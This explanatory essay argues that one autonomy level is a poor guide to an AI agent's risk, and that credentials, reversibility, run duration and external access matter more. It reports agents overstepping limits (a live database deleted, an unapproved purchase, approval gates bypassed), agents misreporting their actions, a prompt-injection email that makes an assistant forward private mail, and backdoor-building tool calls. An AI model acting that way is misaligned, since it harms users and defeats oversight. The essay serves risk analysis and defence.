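# How single autonomy ratings mislead risk assessment of AI agents

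## What an autonomy rating records and how a risk review uses it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function that lets the model do more than write text for its user, such as search the web, query a database, send an email or pay a bill. An autonomy level is a single rank for how independently of a person an agent acts. Companies that deploy agents use these levels to decide how much supervision an agent needs, and some risk reviews rely almost entirely on them. Two agents with the same level can differ widely in the harm they could do, since one may have the passwords to a company's payment system while the other can only edit drafts.

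Neither "agent" nor "autonomy" has a settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent and compared OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents by their relation to the user, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by what the model controls inside the program, as systems whose language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Autonomy scales differ in much the same way, so a number from one scale means little on another.

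### The five levels

Ranked scales of automation long predate language models. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work in 1978, and the car industry grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Several later frameworks for AI agents use the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI program. Each level is named after the role left to the user. The examples below, set in a public office, come from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026).

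| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and invokes or approves each action | An official asks which policy applies, and the agent finds and summarises the rules |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control back and forth and share a view of progress | The agent drafts a permit assessment, and the official edits it and assigns further checks |
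| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | The agent outlines a review of regulations and asks which statutes to put first |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks for approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | The agent prepares a complete case file and waits for sign-off before writing to the record |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | Compliance checks run from end to end, and a supervisor looks at the exceptions |

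The differences between levels are easier to see on a single task. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They split the tasks, and the user can take over any of them. At level 3, the agent does most of the work and consults the user along the way, for instance on which literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but cannot take over the work. At level 4, the agent shows the user its plan only for information, and returns to the user when it reaches a login screen or needs approval for the report's format. At level 5, the agent finishes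 the report alone, working around any obstacles, and the user can only read an activity log or switch the agent off.

Level 4 depends on the approval gate, a point where a named action waits for a person's consent. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes such a gate as a technical component that intercepts each proposed action, shows it to a person and passes on only what the person approves. Safin and Balta call a pause at a fixed step a checkpoint, because it stops the work whatever the agent has produced. They distinguish this from escalation, where the agent itself decides that it should stop, so the pause is only as reliable as the agent's own assessment.

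Products often cover several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers rather than tests. A chat product could be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and anywhere from 3 to 5 in its "deep research" mode. The index rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, with a gate at checkout, and Perplexity's browser agent Comet at 4 to 5, with no way for the user to step in during a run. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build office agents, ranged from 1 to 3 while the customer set up an agent and reached 5 when a change in the data triggered the finished agent. To give any of these products a single number, a reviewer has to choose which mode to rate.

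### What "level 4" means on other scales

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest of its five levels, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program, and at the third it picks a tool and the inputs to it. At the fourth, called the "multi-step agent", the model also decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the scale for self-driving cars, from A.0 for no autonomy to A.5 for full autonomy. An A.4 agent performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the person or organisation it acts for keeps oversight outside those circumstances. An ordinary coding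 agent that writes and runs its own scripts, and stops for consent before it publishes anything, is at level 4 on the scale from Feng and colleagues but at the top level on the one from Mitchell and colleagues.

Industry schemes add further scales, so competent reviewers could give the same agent different numbers depending on which scale they use. Suppose an agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments, and a clerk must approve each payment before it goes out. The agent would be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because the clerk is an approver. It would be at level 3 of the research firm Gartner's (2026) four levels (observe, advise, act with approval, act autonomously). It would be an A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), where A4 means that an agent can delegate authority to others. In Reavis's proposal, which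 starts at 0 for systems that only inform, it would be at level 1. From here on, "level" refers to Feng and colleagues' five-level scale unless otherwise stated.

### The steps of a level-based review

A level-based review is a risk review that sets an agent's controls mainly by its autonomy level. The invoice agent illustrates the steps of such a review.

1. The team that wants the agent describes it: its purpose, its model and tools, the people who will use it.
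2. A reviewer compares the description with the scale and gives the agent a level. The description may be enough for this, but Feng and colleagues also sketch a test. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user helps a little more in each round, beginning with simple approvals, and the level follows from the least help with which the agent passes.
3. The reviewer looks up the controls that go with the level. At Gartner's level 3 these are security testing, an approval process with an audit trail, and a plan for incidents that involve the agent. If the company later drops the clerk's approval, the agent moves to level 4 and the list grows to include continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and circuit breakers that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.
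4. Someone with the right authority approves the deployment. Reavis suggests the business owner for his level 1, a manager and the security team for level 2, a review board for level 3 and an executive who accepts the risk in writing for level 4. He would repeat the review once a year at level 1 and perhaps every week at level 4.

The working assumption is that controls should tighten as the autonomy level rises. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' levels, states this in nearly those words. It is hard to tell how many organisations work this way. Reavis offers his scheme to invite discussion, and he estimates, from conversations and unnamed industry surveys, that most organisations that use agents have no formal classification of autonomy.

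After choosing the level, the reviewer mostly looks things up in the third and fourth steps. A fact that doesn't affect the level can therefore drop out of the review at the second step, even if the team reported it at the first. For example, the description of the invoice agent may well mention that its account can also change suppliers' bank details, but the agent is at level 4 with or without that power.

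Published schemes often partly guard against this. *Many autonomous agents doomed by governance failures* (2026), a CIO.com article, quotes Gartner analyst Shiva Varma as writing that "autonomy level and scope must be assessed independently". Scope here means the breadth of data, systems and permissions that an agent can reach. Gartner's four levels cover only autonomy. Other reviews score autonomy as one factor among several.

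ExxonMobil partly reverses this order by considering risks before it sets an agent's autonomy level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which the company rates each agent twice. Reviewers first rate its capability from C1 to C5, which caps the autonomy they may allow. They then choose an allowed level, from A1 to A5, after weighing the possible impact, who is accountable and whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. An agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data is rated C4, but the company runs it under supervision at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. A second system, which helps engineers with oil-field equipment, could work at A3 but only gives advice, at A2, partly because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment size once a crew has installed the equipment down a well.

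ExxonMobil's reviewers thus look at the risk first and then grant the allowed level as a permission, whereas reviewers in a purely level-based review treat the level as a description and infer the risk from it. A later reader still learns fairly little from the label, because an A3 action gets the same rating whether a person approves it, someone can reverse it, or it has some other safeguard.

### What the level leaves out

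Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment in which it operates. In their report-writing example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. If a developer keeps the user's role fixed and gives the agent new tools or a new environment, the level can stay the same. The scale therefore does not measure the environment, which is where harm occurs. Nor does it measure capability. In another of their examples, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and low capability. The autonomy certificates they propose would apply only to a stated set of tools and a stated environment.

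A hidden property is a feature of a deployment that affects risk and that the autonomy level does not record. Four of them come up repeatedly in work on agents:

- Credential breadth is how many systems, records and operations the keys, tokens and sign-ins within an agent's reach will open. A policy that confines an agent to development systems means nothing, as Reavis points out, if the agent also has working access to the live ones.
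- Reversibility is whether, how fast and how fully someone can undo the effect of an action. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a programmer can undo an agent's change to a source-code repository, but nobody can undo the commands that an agent has executed on an industrial chemical process.
- Run duration is how long, and over how many steps, an agent works before a person looks at what it has done. Of two level 5 agents that file documents, one may have a supervisor who reads the log every hour and the other a supervisor who reads it on Mondays.
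- External access means the outside parties who can put content before the agent, and those whom it can message, pay, publish to or connect to. Both Breeze and Comet can run at level 5, yet Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze as working mainly on a company's internal databases, while Comet reads web pages that anyone may have written.

Autonomy scales differ in how much they reveal about these properties. Gartner's levels 1 and 2 allow only read access, so those ratings limit what an agent's credentials can be used for, but levels 3 and 4 set no comparable limit. Feng and colleagues' scale gives a slight indication of run duration, since they describe agents at levels 3 and 5 as working over long stretches, but they give no figure in hours or steps. The scales reveal almost nothing about reversibility. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify it under the agent's environment, separately from autonomy,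 and Safin and Balta treat it as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. The clerk's approval may stop a wrong payment, but it doesn't make a sent payment reversible.

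## The view that the autonomy level is a fair guide to risk

The clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments can refuse a wrong one before it goes out. People who rely on autonomy levels give most weight to this power to refuse. Their view requires only that a reviewer who knows an agent's level knows roughly how dangerous it is, and won't go far wrong by setting its controls accordingly. Reavis, who would tie both sign-off and review frequency to the level, concedes that autonomy alone does not determine risk.

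### Why the level might track risk

A reviewer can tell from the autonomy level when a person can stop an error. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a three-step scale adapted from work by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. At low autonomy, the system acts only after a person approves. At medium autonomy, it acts unless a person steps in, and at high autonomy, it acts without human involvement. As autonomy rises, the chance to catch a mistake moves from before the action to during it, and then to afterwards.

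*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If Operator had needed his approval at the checkout, he could have said no. The argument that lower autonomy means less risk can therefore work even if the agent makes just as many mistakes at a lower level, as long as people catch some of them.

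A reviewer can also learn the level before anything goes wrong. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, which avoids the cost and danger of a live trial. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact. Reavis says that drivers, insurers and regulators all understand that level 2 automation in a car means the driver must keep watching the road, and he hopes for a similar shared vocabulary for agents.

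The autonomy level might also indicate risks that it does not measure directly. Teams may grant wider access to agents they trust to act alone, and an agent that has to finish a job without asking needs its passwords in advance. Feng and colleagues note that level 4 agents raise security concerns because they store sensitive information such as credentials. If access usually widens with autonomy, a high level would also suggest broad credentials, and perhaps long runs and many outside contacts.

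Some evidence suggests that trust loosens supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's summary of the study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for extended periods instead of approving each step, though they also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. This finding does not show whether they also give it more passwords. The autonomy level would be a poor substitute for access wherever teams grant access for convenience, for example by letting a level 1 assistant sign in with an administrator's account.

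### The argument from ceded control

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people cede control to AI agents. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news articles and other sources. From these they identified fourteen values at stake and judged how greater autonomy affects each. For nine, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, they concluded that risk rises with no offsetting benefit. For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they saw both benefits and risks.

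Their discussion of accuracy shows how risk is supposed to grow with autonomy. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look correct. If an agent picks its own tools, such an error can make it choose the wrong one. If the model also decides what to do next, later steps build on the error, and if it writes and runs its own code, the results may have nothing to do with what anyone wanted. Security risk changes most sharply at the top level of their scale. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. At the top level, the agent can write new code that creates security breaches its developers did not foresee.

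Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

Their ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and the reasoning often ties autonomy to other factors. Mitchell and colleagues say in a single sentence that broader system access, more sophisticated chains of action and reduced human oversight all make agents less safe. To illustrate the risks of flexibility, they imagine an agent connected to a bank account, which it could drain. But the danger comes from the connection, which an agent well below the top level can also have. The argument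 therefore supports the level as a guide to overall risk only if access widens as autonomy rises.

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy changes the kind of risk as well as its size. Less autonomous agents misuse fixed scripts, whereas more autonomous ones can build unsafe plans from corrupted subgoals, and their persistent memory lets problems accumulate. On this account, a reviewer could use the autonomy level to decide which failures to test for, even if the level were a poor guide to how often they happen.

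### Certificates that cap the level

Feng and colleagues propose turning the autonomy level into an enforceable limit. A developer would obtain an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate.

1. The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.
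2. The outside body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent behaves as the case describes, the body issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both.
4. The developer applies again whenever the agent's specifications or its environment change, for example when it gains a tool that can alter a database.

Evaluators could use the certificate to decide what to examine. They might concentrate on long-term planning in agents certified for levels 4 and 5, and on how the agent decides when to ask for feedback in those certified for levels 2 and 3. The renewal rule also covers part of what the level leaves out, since a new tool triggers a fresh check even if the level stays the same.

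The certificate would still limit autonomy rather than risk. Feng and colleagues distinguish an autonomy case from a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a given setting, although they think one could strengthen the other. In their example of how the level can mislead, a level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent fails at the same task. A safety framework might rate the level 4 agent as safer, but if that agent needs only a simple approval from its user to succeed, the two pose similar risks.

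### The Agent Incident Registry

The best data for the view come from a catalogue of agent failures. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, present 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a supporting source and a sentence quoted from it. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels in view. The check could catch mistakes, but it didn't test whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels.

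The registry distinguishes realized harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that has only been shown to be possible. A coding agent on the software platform Replit caused realized harm when it deleted a live database in July 2025. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry does not count this as realized harm because nobody documented harm to a customer.

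Each record also has one of four autonomy labels. An assistant works within an interaction the user starts. An approval-gated copilot stops for confirmation before a consequential action. A semi-autonomous system takes several consequential steps without asking, within a task the user delegated. A fully autonomous system keeps acting without a person approving its actions, like a bot that selects and publishes its own posts. These labels only loosely resemble Feng and colleagues' five levels.

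Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, and excludes cases where a person did the damage by acting on an agent's output. Realized harm occurred in 8% of the records on assistants, 8% of those on approval-gated copilots, 24% of those on semi-autonomous systems, and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. If these shares are taken at face value, full autonomy makes an agent more than six times as dangerous as an assistant.

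### Why the registry does not show an effect of autonomy

Kumar and colleagues reject that reading. The percentages are shares of published records, and nobody knows how many agents ran at each level without trouble. If 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve harm, that does not mean 54% of such agents, or of their runs, cause harm.

The records also became public in different ways. Some describe attacks or attempted attacks "in the wild", meaning outside any test. Others describe safety failures, in which something went wrong without an attacker. A third group consists of responsible disclosures, in which someone reports a weakness in a product, usually before it hurts anybody. The fourth consists of research demonstrations, in which researchers show what an agent could be made to do. Harm is common in the first two groups and very rare in the other two. For each group, the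 table gives the number of records with realized harm out of the total.

| Route to the public | Assistant | Approval-gated copilot | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
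| All routes | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 23 of the 25 approval-gated ones, but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. This difference accounts for most of the rise from 8% to 54%. Among events in the wild and safety failures alone, harm occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants, 2 of 2 for approval-gated copilots, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. These shares are high at every level and do not rise steadily with autonomy.

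The 8% has little to do with safety. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the catalogue's public page, warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". If researchers published another hundred harmless demonstrations against assistants, the assistants' share would fall to about 4% without any assistant becoming safer. One security research site, embracethered.com, has already had a smaller effect of this kind on the overall figures. It supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and without them the overall share of records with harm rises from 24% to 31%.

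Kumar and colleagues also use direct standardisation to estimate the share of harm each autonomy group would show if every group had the same mix of disclosure routes. For each group, they multiply the share of harm on each route by that route's weight in the common mix, then add up the results. With the full catalogue's mix as the standard, the shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

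These figures cover all 487 records, including those where a person acted on an agent's output and 44 about physical machines without generative AI. They describe a different population from the earlier figures, so they don't correct them. They are higher overall, partly because events in the wild and safety failures make up 41% of the full catalogue but only 28% of the 336 records.

Applying the same arithmetic to the table above, with the mix of the 336 records as the standard, gives roughly 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%. Kumar and colleagues publish no such estimate because the approval-gated group has only one record in the wild and one safety failure. Its 28% depends almost entirely on those two events, and the corresponding cells in the full catalogue also hold only one or two records. Fully autonomous systems still come out highest, but two records, one disclosure and one demonstration, contribute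 about six of their 32 percentage points.

A flat result would not prove the level irrelevant, either. If autonomy makes harm more likely, more events involving autonomous agents will come to light as real damage and fewer as researchers' warnings. Holding the disclosure route constant would then remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a check on how the records surfaced, not as a causal adjustment. Successful controls are also largely missing from the data, because people are unlikely to report an incident when, for example, a clerk refuses a wrong payment.

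These labels can also differ from the level in a risk review, even for the same product, because the registry's curators label the highest degree of independent action the agent showed during the event, whereas a reviewer rates the design beforehand. Feng and colleagues class Operator at level 2, but Wang and colleagues, who also judge autonomy from what happened, list the egg purchase as a high-autonomy failure. An agent that bypasses its approval gate may therefore appear in the data as more autonomous than its rating, which could make high autonomy look worse and gates look better than they are.

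Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells agent-security products, which could affect what they collected and how they labelled it. Anaconda (2026) announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI on 4 August, about a month before the authors froze the data. A seller of such products would probably gain from the alarming interpretation of the 54%, so the authors' refusal to endorse it, if anything, counts in their favour.

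### What the view can still claim

The failure of the registry's percentages does not refute the argument about stopping errors, and a separate set of incidents fits that argument. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into a low and a high autonomy band. In the low band, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. In the high band, the user only delegates, approves or observes. The high band held 35% of all the incidents, but it held 54 of the 60 in which people could see a failure and had no real chance to stop it.

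Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such counts, because their databases also reflect which incidents get reported. Their high-autonomy band combines agents whose users act as approvers with agents whose users act as observers, so the counts cannot be used to measure how much an approval gate helps. Offline reconstructions of reported incidents provide more direct support, because user confirmation removed the harm in them.

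Wang and colleagues doubt that lowering the autonomy level is a good safeguard. They identified twelve kinds of failure and found all of them in both autonomy bands, and conclude that less autonomy changes the form of a failure rather than preventing it. A defender of levels can reply that the form matters a great deal. One of the low-band cases that left no time to intervene was an Apple Intelligence phone notification that announced the winner of a darts final before the match took place. Apple could correct that error more easily than a company can recover a deleted database.

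This defence holds only if the approval step works. Wang and colleagues describe agents that skip the step, systems that don't require approval for the operation that matters, and people who approve without looking. The claim that the autonomy level indicates an agent's access cannot be tested with the registry, which has no usable data on which tools the agents could reach.

A reviewer with limited time could reasonably begin with the level 5 agents, since nobody approves their actions in advance. But the registry's records don't justify approving an assistant without review. Seven of its 83 assistant records involved harm to a real party, and four of those seven involved no attacker.

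## The view that risk depends on what the agent can reach and undo

Many security engineers rate an agent by the damage it could do and treat a person's approval as one safeguard among several. They assume the model will sometimes make a mistake, or that someone will trick it. The risk then depends on what the agent can read, change, send or spend, and on how much of the damage someone can repair.

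### Excessive agency

The clearest version of the view comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its list for applications built on language models includes a weakness called excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. An honest error and a successful attack therefore count as the same weakness. The entry lists three root causes:

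- Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it doesn't need. A developer wants an agent to read documents, for instance, but picks a tool that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions means that the agent's accounts can do more than the job requires. A tool that only has to read a database may sign in with an account that can also change and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that the agent takes high-impact actions without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking.

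An autonomy level bears mainly on the last of these.

OWASP illustrates all three causes with an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email, using a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker exploits this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker's email tells the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP offers one remedy per cause, any one of which would stop this leak: a tool that can only read mail, a sign-in that grants read-only access, or a rule that the user must review each message and press "send".

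Requiring approval works only if the user spots the bad message every time, whereas a read-only sign-in works even if the attacker has fooled the model and the user isn't watching. But read-only remedies suit only an agent that can do its job without sending anything. If the assistant also has to answer email, its developer must let it send messages and rely on approval or on limits to who can receive them.

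OWASP also recommends that the mail server or database check every request against a security policy, so that the model never decides what it may do. It says that activity logs and limits on how often the agent can act reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

OWASP updated the list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and its three root causes stayed the same. When OWASP (2026) publicised the new edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing controls on what systems can access, decide and do. The ranking combines expert opinion with incident data, so third place does not measure how often excessive agency causes harm. Prompt injection, for example, ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine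 reports that it would miss the top ten on incident counts alone.

People who hold this view still want approval gates. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android developers, recommends both strict limits on tools and permissions and human approval for all high-impact operations. They disagree with level-based review about whether the approval arrangement alone is enough to assess an agent's risk.

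### A simple model of expected loss

A short formula makes the disagreement more precise:

**expected loss = N × q × (1 − c) × V × u**

- N is the number of consequential actions the agent takes in some period.
- q is the chance that any one of them is wrong.
- c is the chance that a person stops a wrong action before it takes effect.
- V is the value within reach of a wrong action.
- u is the share of that value that nobody can recover.

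The expected harm between human checks is N × q × (1 − c) × V × u. N is the number of actions the agent takes, q is the chance that an action is wrong, and c is the chance that someone stops a wrong action. V × u is the harm from each wrong action that nobody stops. V depends on how broad the agent's credentials are, and u depends on whether its actions can be reversed. The autonomy level mainly indicates c. Longer runs between checks raise N, and external access can raise q by giving attackers a way in.

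Suppose a company runs two agents, both at level 4. One issues refunds to customers from an account that holds $2,000, and the company can recover 95% of a mistaken refund. The other pays suppliers from an account that holds $500,000, and the company can recover only 20% of a mistaken payment. Each agent takes 1,000 consequential actions a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so the company should expect one error a year from each. For simplicity, assume an error puts the whole account balance at risk. The table shows the expected loss for both agents, along with two variations in how closely people supervise them.

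| Agent | Level | c | V | u | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 4 | 0.5 | $2,000 | 0.05 | $50 |
| Refunds, with no approver | 5 | 0 | $2,000 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Supplier payments | 4 | 0.5 | $500,000 | 0.8 | $200,000 |
| Supplier payments, with a more careful approver | 4 | 0.95 | $500,000 | 0.8 | $20,000 |

At the same autonomy level and with equally attentive approvers, the payment agent's expected loss is 4,000 times the refund agent's. An approver who catches 95% of errors instead of half would cut it to $20,000, still 400 times the refund agent's $50. To bring it down to $50, the approver could miss only one wrong payment in 8,000. Keeping just $10,000 in the account would reduce the loss more than the better approver would, because the expected loss would be $4,000 even if the approver caught only half the errors.

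A reviewer who sets controls by autonomy level would give the most attention to the refund agent that has no approver, because it is the only agent at level 5. But its expected loss is 1/200 that of the carefully supervised payment agent.

The example's numbers are invented, and different ones could make the autonomy level a better guide to risk. If both agents drew on similar accounts and their errors were equally hard to reverse, the approver's attention would account for most of the difference in risk between them. The argument against relying on the level is that accounts, databases and machines differ in value by factors of thousands or millions, while adding an approver who catches 95% of errors divides the loss by only 20.

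### Where the model fails

The formula treats its factors as separate, although a change in one often changes another. Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if errors are no more common, and no harder to catch, where the stakes are high. Consider an agent with 900 actions that each put $1,000 at stake and 100 that each put $100,000 at stake. One random error that nobody catches or reverses costs $10,900 on average. An attacker who can choose which action goes wrong will pick a large one, causing a loss of $100,000. A clerk who checks large payments more closely than small ones has the opposite effect.

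People also supervise differently as tasks become more complex. In its study of agent use, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, a longer task both raises N and lowers c. Experienced users of Claude Code skipped manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Their interruptions may make up for some of the missing approvals, but nobody has measured how much.

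The chance of an error, q, also depends on the agent's surroundings. A command that is safe on a test database can be a disaster on a live one, so giving the agent a new password changes q even if the model and its instructions stay the same. In practice, it is hard to change what an agent can reach without also changing how often its actions are wrong.

An average can also hide how uneven the losses are. For the payment agent with the less careful approver, the expected loss is $200,000, but in about 61% of years the company would lose nothing. In the other 39% it would lose at least $400,000, which a small firm might not survive. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, so if one misunderstanding affects a whole batch of payments, bad years will be rarer but much worse. Dollars are also a poor measure of the harm when an agent leaks someone's medical history, because the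 leak can't be undone.

The formula is therefore better for comparing agents than for forecasting losses. A reviewer who knows the factors only roughly can still see that a 250-fold difference in V matters more than a 10-fold difference in (1 − c).

### Risk and autonomy in a million tool calls

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, also offers some evidence of how far autonomy and potential damage diverge in practice. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. Claude, Anthropic's language model, scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy means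 that it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. The table shows some of the clusters it published as examples of high risk or high autonomy.

| What the agent was doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal API keys, which work like passwords for programs | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Running automated checks on the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
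| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The backdoors and the health checks have the same autonomy score, but their risk scores are 6.0 and 1.1. Moving reactive chemicals scores more than twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency, despite having much lower autonomy. Anthropic chose these clusters from the extremes, so they can't show how closely autonomy and risk are related overall. Across all clusters, Anthropic found that most actions scored low for risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Only a few clusters had both high autonomy and high risk.

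The risk score reflects how severe an error's consequences would be and largely leaves out how likely the error is. In the formula's terms, it is closer to V × u than to expected loss. The study therefore supports the claim that potential damage and autonomy are different, but it does not show which agents cause the most harm.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same rate held at a particular company, a person could approve every irreversible action by reviewing about eight calls in every thousand. The rate may be higher in other kinds of work, because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files. Claude also judged each call separately, so it could miss damage that builds up over several individually harmless steps.

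The scores have other weaknesses. Claude assigned them, and Anthropic uses them to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Its staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, although they validated the method on internal data where possible. Many of the riskiest calls may have been tests. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really took place. If the backdoor cluster consists of tests, it shows what an agent could be doing at an autonomy score of 8.0, but not what customers' agents usually do.

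The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have published newer scores of this kind. Anthropic later studied how people direct a coding agent, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter can change an agent's surroundings and keep everything else the same. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this with a framework called ROGUE-AI, which rebuilds reported incidents offline as matched replications. Agents run each replication in two versions that differ only in whether the hazard blamed for the incident is present.

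1. AI agents search for public reports of incidents and check each one against the most detailed source they can open. The researchers started from 253 reports and built 108 replications of 96 incidents.
2. Another agent breaks the report's claim into five parts: the task, the environment, the hazard, the harmful action and the harm. For the Replit deletion, the hazard is a set of software tests that shares the live database, and the harmful action is running those tests.
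3. A coding agent builds the two versions, and a model from a different company reviews them. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database. A scripted reckless agent must cause harm in the version with the hazard and must be unable to cause it in the control.
4. The models under test run each version three times. Ordinary code then decides whether harm occurred, by inspecting files, account balances, sent mail and the like. The agent's own account doesn't count, because agents often misreport what they did.

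The quantity of interest is the difference that the hazard makes to the chance of harm:

**effect of the hazard = Pr(harm | do(hazard)) − Pr(harm | do(no hazard))**

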